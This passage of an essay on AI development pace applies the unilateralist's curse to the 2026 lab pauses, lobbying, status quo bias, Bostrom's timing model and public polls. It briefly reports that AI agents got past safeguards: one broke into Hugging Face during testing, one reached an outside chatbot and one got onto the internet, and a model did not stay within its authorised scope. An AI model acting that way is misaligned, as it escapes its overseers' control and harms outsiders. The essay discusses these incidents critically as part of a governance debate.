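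The incident happened while OpenAI was measuring what its own systems could do, not while the agents were working for customers, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the test. A company can endanger outsiders with a model it keeps on its own servers, so holding back a release no longer answers every objection to building the model. In September an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's safeguards and reached an outside chatbot, which suggests the problem was not confined to hacking tests.

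Amodei thought every frontier company should behave as if the break-in had happened to it, because similar but less severe incidents had occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic. He worried that within six to twelve months a swarm with the same faults and greater abilities might take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast comes from the head of a rival company, but he said the actual damage was minimal, so he had little to gain from exaggerating the incident itself.

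The incident therefore shows that training and testing can be unilateral acts in the sense relevant to the curse, because one group's decision exposes people to risk without giving them a say. It doesn't show that the decision was a mistake, since OpenAI might have judged the value of its research correctly and failed only to secure the testing environment. But that failure also harmed outsiders, most of whom would have been excluded from a vote among AI developers on whether to run such tests.

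### Did the labs lobby for restraint?

Barnett's test gave a different result a year later. According to Axios, on 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. In July more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that companies and countries were under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and that the world lacked the tools to control the pace of AI development across the whole frontier. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

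The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, so the statement was not a staff revolt. The signatories asked for the ability to pause rather than an actual pause, which a person could support while thinking that the current pace was about right.

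Amodei went further on 12 September, writing that companies must improve their models more slowly. He proposed that every frontier lab give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He thought that "even an extra year or two" before models became critically capable would greatly reduce the danger. Barnett's opponent had predicted in 2025 that AI company leaders would want about that much time.

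Altman replied the same day that he agreed about the need to pace the frontier, and he promised to admit evaluators too. Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'* (2026) reported that Musk wrote that Amodei was right. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) counted endorsements of a slower pace from the four biggest labs within nine hours. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not join them. According to the news site ETV Bharat, he implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and mentioned that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. That is a reasonable defence of letting each company decide for itself, but this approach doesn't help a company that fears what the others will decide.

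The clearest evidence that Anthropic prefers collective restraint is that it wants the law to require a longer wait than the one it has adopted alone. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable ones. He asked Congress to make everyone wait 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long. Under Barnett's test, this is what one would expect from a company held back by competition.

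Not all of the labs' lobbying is evidence that they want shared restraint. Amodei also asked Congress to pass three bills that would tighten export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). Those bills would slow China rather than Anthropic. Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat bills for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

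David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules to suit itself. He argues that audits and similar duties are fixed costs that big labs can afford and makers of small custom models cannot, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report. His objection has some force against audits, if they applied to small companies, but much less against the waiting period, which would mainly delay the few labs that advance the frontier.

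Barnett could also answer that the labs changed their estimates. Amodei says he thought a pause made little sense in 2023, and that he changed his mind because of the break-in and because AI had begun to speed up its own development. That supports Barnett's view that beliefs about risk matter a lot. But even after Amodei came to believe that everyone was moving too fast, he thought most of the remedy had to come from an agreement or a law. His new beliefs explain why he wants to slow down, but he doesn't do much more of it by himself because of competition.

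It remains unclear how much restraint the labs would accept if each could be sure that the others would do the same. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. Mowshowitz would like him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. If so, competition is his main obstacle. Mowshowitz presumes that he would not, which would mean that he disagrees with the pause movement about facts or values, and that a guarantee that his rivals would also pause would not resolve the disagreement.

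### Promises to pause and actual pauses

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor and Transformer, Anthropic dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, and it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new position is Shulman's argument about slack applied to a company.

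The new condition makes a pause much less likely. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei saying that the leading American labs "are rarely more than a few months apart". If every lab adopted Anthropic's condition, only the leader could be required to stop, and in most months no lab would have a large enough lead. Whether a lab paused would depend less on how dangerous its model was than on how close its nearest rival was.

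In practice, though, companies paused several times in 2026 without waiting for the others:

| Company | When | What it stopped | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August | Some training of its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run until 28 August | The break-in at Hugging Face |
| Anthropic | August | Outside tests of hacking skill and some riskier training, for several weeks | Better alignment and security |
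| OpenAI | September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | An internal model got past safeguards and onto the internet |
| Anthropic | November to January | The main training of its next model, for at least six weeks | Better alignment and security, with no incident behind it |

Some of these details come from the companies' own posts, including OpenAI's "Path to Astra" and Anthropic's "Improving our alignment and security efforts". Reuters reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

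Gao's remark that nobody will stop unilaterally is therefore too strong if it covers short, partial stops. Both of OpenAI's pauses followed a security failure, when halting also protected the company from further trouble. Anthropic's November delay is better evidence that a lab will accept a disadvantage for safety, because no incident forced it. A six-week delay uses up about half of a three-month lead if rivals carry on as before.

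The delay was also incomplete. Anthropic continued its smaller research projects, which will make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The company announced the delay eleven days after a stock market listing that raised $81.3 billion, when it had less need to impress new investors than a month earlier. Still, it moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to security and safeguards, and it plans to extend the delay if it is dissatisfied with its progress in January.

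NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its September pause came at a "real competitive cost" and complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. This lack of information is one of the conditions that produce the curse, and labs could reduce it without a treaty by telling one another when and why they stop. Evaluators inside each company could verify its account. Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun to let evaluators in, but Mowshowitz finds that neither has given them the full access an employee has, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

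### Who could refuse

The American government has so far declined to arrange a slowdown. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He was predicting that China would refuse, not judging that a joint pause would do harm. If Chinese officials make the same prediction about the United States, both countries will keep going even if each would prefer that both stop. This can happen without either government misjudging the value of a pause, so the 29% chance of an honest mistake understates the difficulty.

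Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, also listed the labs' desire for profit and President Trump's resistance among the obstacles, and noted that the companies could in theory slow down whenever they liked. On 29 September the leading labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising to police themselves. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It does not oblige anyone to slow down. By the end of November, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed no new law on the subject.

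Anthropic and OpenAI then made rival proposals on the same day. Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman suggested that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and raise those limits as safety methods improve. Their proposal relies partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that ignored it, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Pachocki has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between labs.

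An agreement of that kind is a spoiler case, since one lab can defeat it by refusing to join and the others have no remedy. Amodei instead wants a law that lets public agencies or licensed examiners block the training or release of a model. The law would need a majority in Congress rather than the consent of every lab, so Zuckerberg, for example, could no longer defeat an American slowdown by declining to join. China could still refuse, so Amodei combines the law with export controls.

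Legislation can also produce the reverse curse that Barnett described. Amodei wants individual states to be free to adopt stricter rules than Congress does. Suppose ten states each judge a new model independently, and a ban in any one of them keeps it off the national market. If the model is worth +1, there is an 82% chance that at least one state wrongly bans it. States could avoid much of this problem by requiring reports or tests while leaving the power to block models with one federal body, though a single body can also be wrong.

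Others think that Amodei's plan asks for too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new models entirely, and many believe that the most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, as Ya Libnan relays from Axios. Labs select optimists when they hire, so doubts among their staff deserve more weight than the same doubts among outsiders. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that his proposals were coolly received outside Anthropic. That may change in January 2027, when the Democrats take control of both houses of Congress.

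## Whether carrying on is a neutral default

In the debates over a pause, people who wanted to slow down usually had to make a case for it, while those who wanted to continue mostly had to criticize that case. This is fair if continuing is a neutral default, but less fair if continuing and slowing down are both choices that somebody makes for everyone else.

### Keeping the state or keeping the trend

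Leaving AI as it is could mean keeping the present state, in which existing models stay in use and nobody trains a more capable one, or keeping the present trend, in which companies go on training more capable models at about the current rate. Nobody can have both, because each new model changes the state. Supporters of a pause and labs that want to continue their work can therefore both claim to be defending the status quo.

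Bostrom and Ord (2006) draw a similar distinction in *The Reversal Test*, between the status quo as the current value of some quantity and the status quo as whatever will happen if nobody intervenes. For AI, the status quo in the second sense depends on whose inaction is meant. If a government does nothing, the labs will keep scaling, so continued progress looks to a legislator like the natural course of events. But a lab that does nothing will have the same models next year, because scaling continues only if people raise billions of dollars, buy chips and start training runs. The relevant baseline for judging whether a lab has acted unilaterally is the lab's own inaction, so each larger model it trains is an initiative in the sense used in the original model of the curse.

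Leaving things alone may not preserve the trend either. Amodei says AI has begun to speed up its own development. If so, progress under the same rules will be faster next year than this year, and someone would have to intervene to keep the pace steady.

### What the label is worth

The choice of baseline would matter little if people judged an option the same way whatever its label. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) tested whether they do by asking 486 students, mostly first-year business students, about hypothetical decisions. In one question, the student has inherited a large sum from a great-uncle and can invest it in a moderate-risk company, a riskier company, treasury bills or municipal bonds. One group saw these four options on equal terms. Other groups read that the great-uncle had already put much of the money into one of the four, and that switching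 would cost almost nothing in tax and fees.

When no investment was the status quo, 32% of the students chose municipal bonds. The share was 47% when the money was already in the bonds and 21% when it was in something else. The effect was weaker for the other three investments. Pooling six questions of this kind, Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimated that, in a choice between two options, one that half of people would otherwise choose gets about 59% when it is the status quo. An option that only 39% would otherwise choose could still narrowly win as the status quo.

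Another of their questions is closer to the dispute about AI, because the answer is an amount on a scale. Students played a water commissioner dividing a limited supply between a town and its farmers during a drought. Depending on the version they received, they learned that the previous commissioner had given the town 100,000, 200,000 or 300,000 acre-feet in an earlier drought. On average, they gave the town 153,000, 183,000 and 200,000 acre-feet respectively. They also used the other information in the question, but their allocations depended partly on the previous commissioner's.

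These students had nothing at stake. But *Revisiting status quo bias* (Xiao, Lam and colleagues, 2021) repeated four of the questions with two groups of just over 300 Americans and found the bias in three of the four, including the question about an inheritance but not the one about car colour.

If people judge AI policy in the same way, a pace that few would have chosen from scratch could keep majority support simply because it is the current one. The bias can also favor slowing down, because someone who thinks of today's models as the status quo may give too little weight to what better ones could do.

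### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord proposed a test for status quo bias. If somebody thinks that raising a quantity would have bad consequences overall, and that lowering it would too, they need to explain why its present value is better than those on either side. If they can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias. A quantity can usually take many values, and few of them are better than the values on either side, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the present value were one of them.

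Bostrom and Ord's main example is human intelligence. Many people believe that a safe way of making everyone more intelligent would do more harm than good, but hardly anyone wants to make everyone less intelligent. Bostrom and Ord do not discuss AI, but the pace of AI development could also go up or down. Someone who says that slower progress would be worse can be asked whether faster progress would be better. If they say yes, their view is consistent, but it is now a proposal for acceleration and needs evidence like any other proposal. If they say no, they have to explain why the pace that investors, chip makers and rival labs happen to have produced is the right one.

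Bostrom and Ord accept that such explanations sometimes exist. Evolution, for instance, has probably set the size of the human heart near its best value, and the market might do the same for the pace of AI. But they point out that evolution selects for reproduction rather than a good life, and competition selects for returns to investors rather than the public interest. Barnett tried to show that the labs' interests align with the public's by arguing that the labs share everyone's danger, but this argument fails if the heads of labs have much more to gain than other people do.

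The cost of changing can also justify staying put. The United States keeps its customary units because switching to metric would be expensive, though few people doubt that metric is better. A sudden slowdown in AI would leave chips idle and disrupt contracts. Those costs come once, but a badly chosen pace does harm every year.

Another possible defence is that it may be wise to leave things alone when a change offers little and could go badly wrong. This argument from caution works well for keeping AI as it is now but poorly for continuing the current trend, because the trend leads to systems nobody has any experience of.

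The head of a lab may also honestly believe that its present pace is the best one available to it, because slowing down alone would give rivals the lead and speeding up would mean neglecting safety. Every lab could truthfully say this even if all of them would prefer to slow down together. The test therefore has to be applied to the pace of the whole field.

Supporters of a pause have trouble when the test concerns capability instead of speed. They think more capable models would be bad, which raises the question of whether less capable ones would be better. A few might like to go back to the models of 2020. Most would not, so they need to explain why the level reached on the day the pause begins is the right place to stop. Their best reply is that people have some experience with the existing models and none with the next ones. That is a good reason to wait while researchers learn more,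 but a weaker reason for a permanent ban.

### Reversing the test

Bostrom and Ord add a second version, the double reversal test, for people who think that both changes would be bad. A poison in the water supply threatens to cause mild brain damage, and doctors offset it with a therapy that permanently raises intelligence. Years later, the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everybody cleverer than they were at the start. Almost nobody would put new poison in the water to prevent this. But if the higher intelligence is good then, it is hard to see why the therapy would have been bad without the poison. The test takes account of transition costs and risk, because the person has already considered them in deciding not to reverse the therapy.

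Suppose, as a parallel case for AI, that a new training method is about to double the speed of progress. Congress responds with a compulsory waiting period after each training run, like the one Amodei wants, which brings the speed back to today's. Some years later the method stops producing gains, and if the waiting period stays, progress will fall to about half of today's speed. Anyone who would keep the waiting period at that point has a strong reason to want one now, while anyone who would repeal it still has to explain why today's speed is preferable.

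The case also works in the opposite direction. Suppose a chip shortage halves the speed of progress, governments restore it by subsidising the labs, and the shortage then ends. Someone who would keep the subsidies at that point should favour introducing them today.

I expect few people on either side have firm answers to both cases. If so, much of their confidence about the present pace comes from its being the present pace. The tests deal only with consequences, though. Bostrom and Ord leave open whether some ways of bringing about a good result are wrong in themselves, and the complaint that nobody asked the public is partly an objection of that kind.

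### Reasons for carrying on

The case for continuing does not depend entirely on calling it a neutral default. Building a frontier model is lawful, and a company that obeys the law does not normally need permission from people who dislike its plans. Many customers, investors and researchers have also in some sense approved by choosing to pay for, fund or work on the models.

A general rule against acting before others agree would also do harm. Hornbein's *The unilateralist's curse is mostly good* calls an undiscriminating principle of conformity "just one more source of drag on progress across the board". One reader objected that inventors used to mainly affect when things happened. If one person had not invented the machine gun, someone else would have done so slightly later, but an invention might now settle humanity's fate for good. Another reader replied that people in every age could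 have made the same claim. Past ages did survive their inventions, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because if they had not, nobody would be here to discuss it.

Delay also does harm, as Bostrom (2026) argues at length in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, published ten years after his and his colleagues' paper on the unilateralist's curse. He points out that 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could prevent most of those deaths. He compares humanity to a patient with a fatal condition who is considering risky surgery. He prefers this to the comparison critics often make with Russian roulette, in which a person who declines to play is safe.

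In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence goes well, their yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy twenty-year-old, which corresponds to a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, which happens with probability x, everyone dies at once. Launching it increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

and so whenever x is below about 97%. The figure depends heavily on the medical promise. If success added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the limit would drop to 33%.

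Bostrom then asks when to launch. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now (1 in 40) and m₁ the rate after a success (1 in 1,400), and suppose that safety research shrinks the remaining risk at a rate r per year. His formula for the best date implies that one should launch as soon as the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, waiting is worthwhile only while the risk is above about 19%. Below that level, another year of ordinary deaths takes away more life expectancy than another year of research saves. People should therefore wait about nine years if the risk starts at 50%, and not wait at all if it starts at 10%.

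In later versions of the model, Bostrom allows for people who care less about distant years and dislike gambling with their lives, which usually lengthens the wait modestly. He also assumes that safety research goes fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. The best plan is then often to develop the system quickly and pause for some months or a few years before deploying it fully.

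In many of Bostrom's scenarios, it would be best to reach the capability sooner than the world is going to, then wait longer than a competitive market would allow. He is therefore not defending the present pace, and he passes the reversal test. He also says that the analysis does not by itself support any policy, partly because a real pause could go wrong. It might drive development to less scrupulous countries, exempt the military, or turn into a permanent ban. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that the next models arrived in a more dangerous jump. A leader that uses part of its lead to take precautions avoids many of these problems, but he notes that leads are now only a few months.

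### Whose lives count

Bostrom's calculation counts only people alive now, as does the organisation in the EA Forum primer that deploys because it ignores future generations. His arithmetic shows how strong that organisation's case can look when only those people count.

Bostrom does not claim that this is the right viewpoint. He opens the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* by warning that it leaves out important factors. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a commenter expected people to quote the surgery comparison as a vague argument for acceleration. The person who replied said that the viewpoint might be one component of a more plausible view, but that they would not endorse it all things considered. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush and calls that position abhorrent under present circumstances.

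Even among people alive today, no single launch date is best for everyone. Bostrom observes that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from an early launch, while the young and comfortable lose less by waiting. He adds in a footnote that some people may have their own reasons to go faster, such as glory, profit or influence. Binder's earlier paper, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), raises a similar worry. He found that humanity as a whole might rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to accept more.

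The surgery comparison also leaves out consent. A surgeon has to respect a patient's refusal, but a company that launched superintelligence would be making the decision for everybody, including people who had refused.

### Permission and consent

The law has not supplied that consent. Companies may build superintelligence because nobody has prohibited it, not because legislators weighed it up and decided to allow it. This argument was weaker by 2026, since the American president had heard the case for slowing down and rejected it. An elected government made that decision, but the risk extended to people in every country.

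Customers do not consent on other people's behalf either. Someone can decide that a chatbot is worth its price without deciding whether the company should train its successor, and people who never use a chatbot would be exposed to that successor too. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* complained in 2023 that a handful of chief executives had decided for everybody that such AI should exist. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, told Vox that power was already so concentrated that people could not even collectively propose to leave it unbuilt.

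Bostrom and colleagues suggest a majority vote as one way to counter the curse. Nobody has held one on AI, but opinion polls are a rough substitute. The figures below come from Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*, The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025), Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* and Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

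| Poll | Who answered | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute and YouGov, 2023 | 1,001 Americans | Slow AI development down or speed it up | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| Axios Harris, 2025 | American public | Get AI right even if progress is slower, or advance rapidly despite mistakes | 77% get it right, 23% advance rapidly |
| Fox News, December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Develop carefully to manage risks, or advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 careful, 2 in 10 rapid |
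| AP-NORC, October 2026 | American adults | AI is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

Respondents to the Harris and Fox questions had to choose between care and haste, and few people will openly favour haste. The AP-NORC question is more informative because the present pace was one of the possible answers. Status quo bias should push people towards "about right", yet barely a quarter chose it. About three-quarters of Democrats said "too fast", as did about half of Republicans.

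These results clearly show opposition to the present pace, but they are much less clear about what should replace it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September 2026, in which people wanted to slow AI down and very few wanted to stop it completely. Most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. Both are possible only if China slows down as well, so the poll gives more support to a coordinated slowdown than to one by the United States alone. In the AI Policy Institute's other 2023 poll, 63% of 1,118 people went further and said that regulation should actively prevent superintelligence.

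A poll is also a poor way to assess a technical risk. The public has less information than the labs, and people's errors are not independent. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, said that people relate to the film *Terminator*, and many answers influenced by the same film provide little more evidence than one. Bostrom and colleagues mention limiting a vote to people competent enough to assess the initiative. That would favour the experts, most of whom have chosen to work in the field.

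The labs' own employees have not given a clear verdict either. More than a thousand signed the July 2026 statement on pacing the frontier, but they asked only for the means to slow down, and the statement is little evidence of what those who didn't sign think. The signatures do show that concern about pace is not confined to outsiders who have misunderstood the technology.

If the labs voted on whether to keep training, some might ignore the result. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations that can each carry out a geoengineering project. Four agree to abide by a majority vote, while the fifth wants to vote but will go ahead whatever the result. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that it might be unfair to let the fifth nation influence a decision it would not respect. By the same reasoning, a lab that would keep training after losing a vote has a weak claim to take part in it. This objection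 does not apply to members of the public, who cannot train frontier models themselves.

### What already holds people back

The principle of conformity is meant to correct a bias towards acting alone, but how much correction people need depends on what else influences them. Hornbein lists pressures that already discourage people from acting against their group. People copy those around them even when they can see that the others are wrong, as the psychologist Solomon Asch found in his conformity experiments. They are loyal to friends and factions. Dissenters may face lawsuits, lose funding or promotion, and in harsher places go to prison. If these pressures are strong enough, an extra warning against acting alone makes matters worse.

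Bostrom and colleagues accept the logic, as they did in discussing Ellsberg, but they think the balance has shifted in science. Scholars before the Enlightenment had good reason to defer to the Church, but scientists today win prizes for being original and first. There may be little to hold them back, and the curse may be more dangerous than ever.

Hornbein, and Bostrom and colleagues, were writing about unilateralists in general, but in AI their points apply to two different groups. Critics of the labs face most of the pressures on Hornbein's list. Employees who speak out risk their jobs and friendships, and some who left Anthropic had signed away the right to criticise it. Wei Dai kept quiet for years about his refusal to invest. Investors have a financial reason not to complain, and picketers risk ridicule and arrest.

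AI builders receive the rewards that Bostrom and colleagues describe. OpenAI's founding researchers got a large pay rise the day after its launch, and both OpenAI and Anthropic later attracted many billions of dollars. *Time* named the "Architects of AI" its Person of the Year in December 2025, as Fox News noted.

The model can include these pressures. Suppose that four critics could each take some step, and that each judges its value with the usual error of 1. The trouble of acting already keeps them to a threshold of 1, as with the small group of picketers. Bostrom and colleagues advise the same threshold for four people. Suppose that four builders judge with the same error, but that money and prestige make them willing to go ahead on any estimate above −0.5. The sizes of the cost and the reward are invented. The table shows what happens if everyone is then advised to raise their threshold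 by 1.

| Group of four | Chance that a step worth −1 goes ahead | Chance that a step worth +1 goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Critics, without the advice | 9% | 94% |
| Critics, with the advice | under 1% | 50% |
| Builders, without the advice | 77% | nearly 100% |
| Builders, with the advice | 24% | 99% |

The critics were already as cautious as they should be, and the advice makes them abandon half of their good initiatives. The builders remain too bold even after following it, and would need to raise their threshold by 1.5 to reach the right level. The advice therefore has unequal effects even when both groups follow it, and giving it only to the critics makes the imbalance larger.

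The example has limits. Far more than four people could protest or raise a public alarm, and in a large group the trouble of protesting does little to prevent a foolish protest. Some critics have little to lose, since they can post anonymously or win attention and standing among people who already agree with them. Some builders risk a good deal, since most new companies fail and investors can refuse to fund them.

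How much to discount someone's judgment should therefore depend more on their situation than on which side they are on. A person who can publish an alarming claim at no personal risk, as thousands of others could, still has good reason to check with other people first. An employee with inside knowledge of a danger has few colleagues who know what she knows, and the risk of speaking out will already have silenced most of those who are unsure. She should still check her facts, but the unilateralist's curse gives her little additional reason to stay silent. A founder who has been offered several billion dollars is instead under pressure to go ahead, and the investors' enthusiasm reflects what they expect to earn, not whether the company will be good for anyone else.
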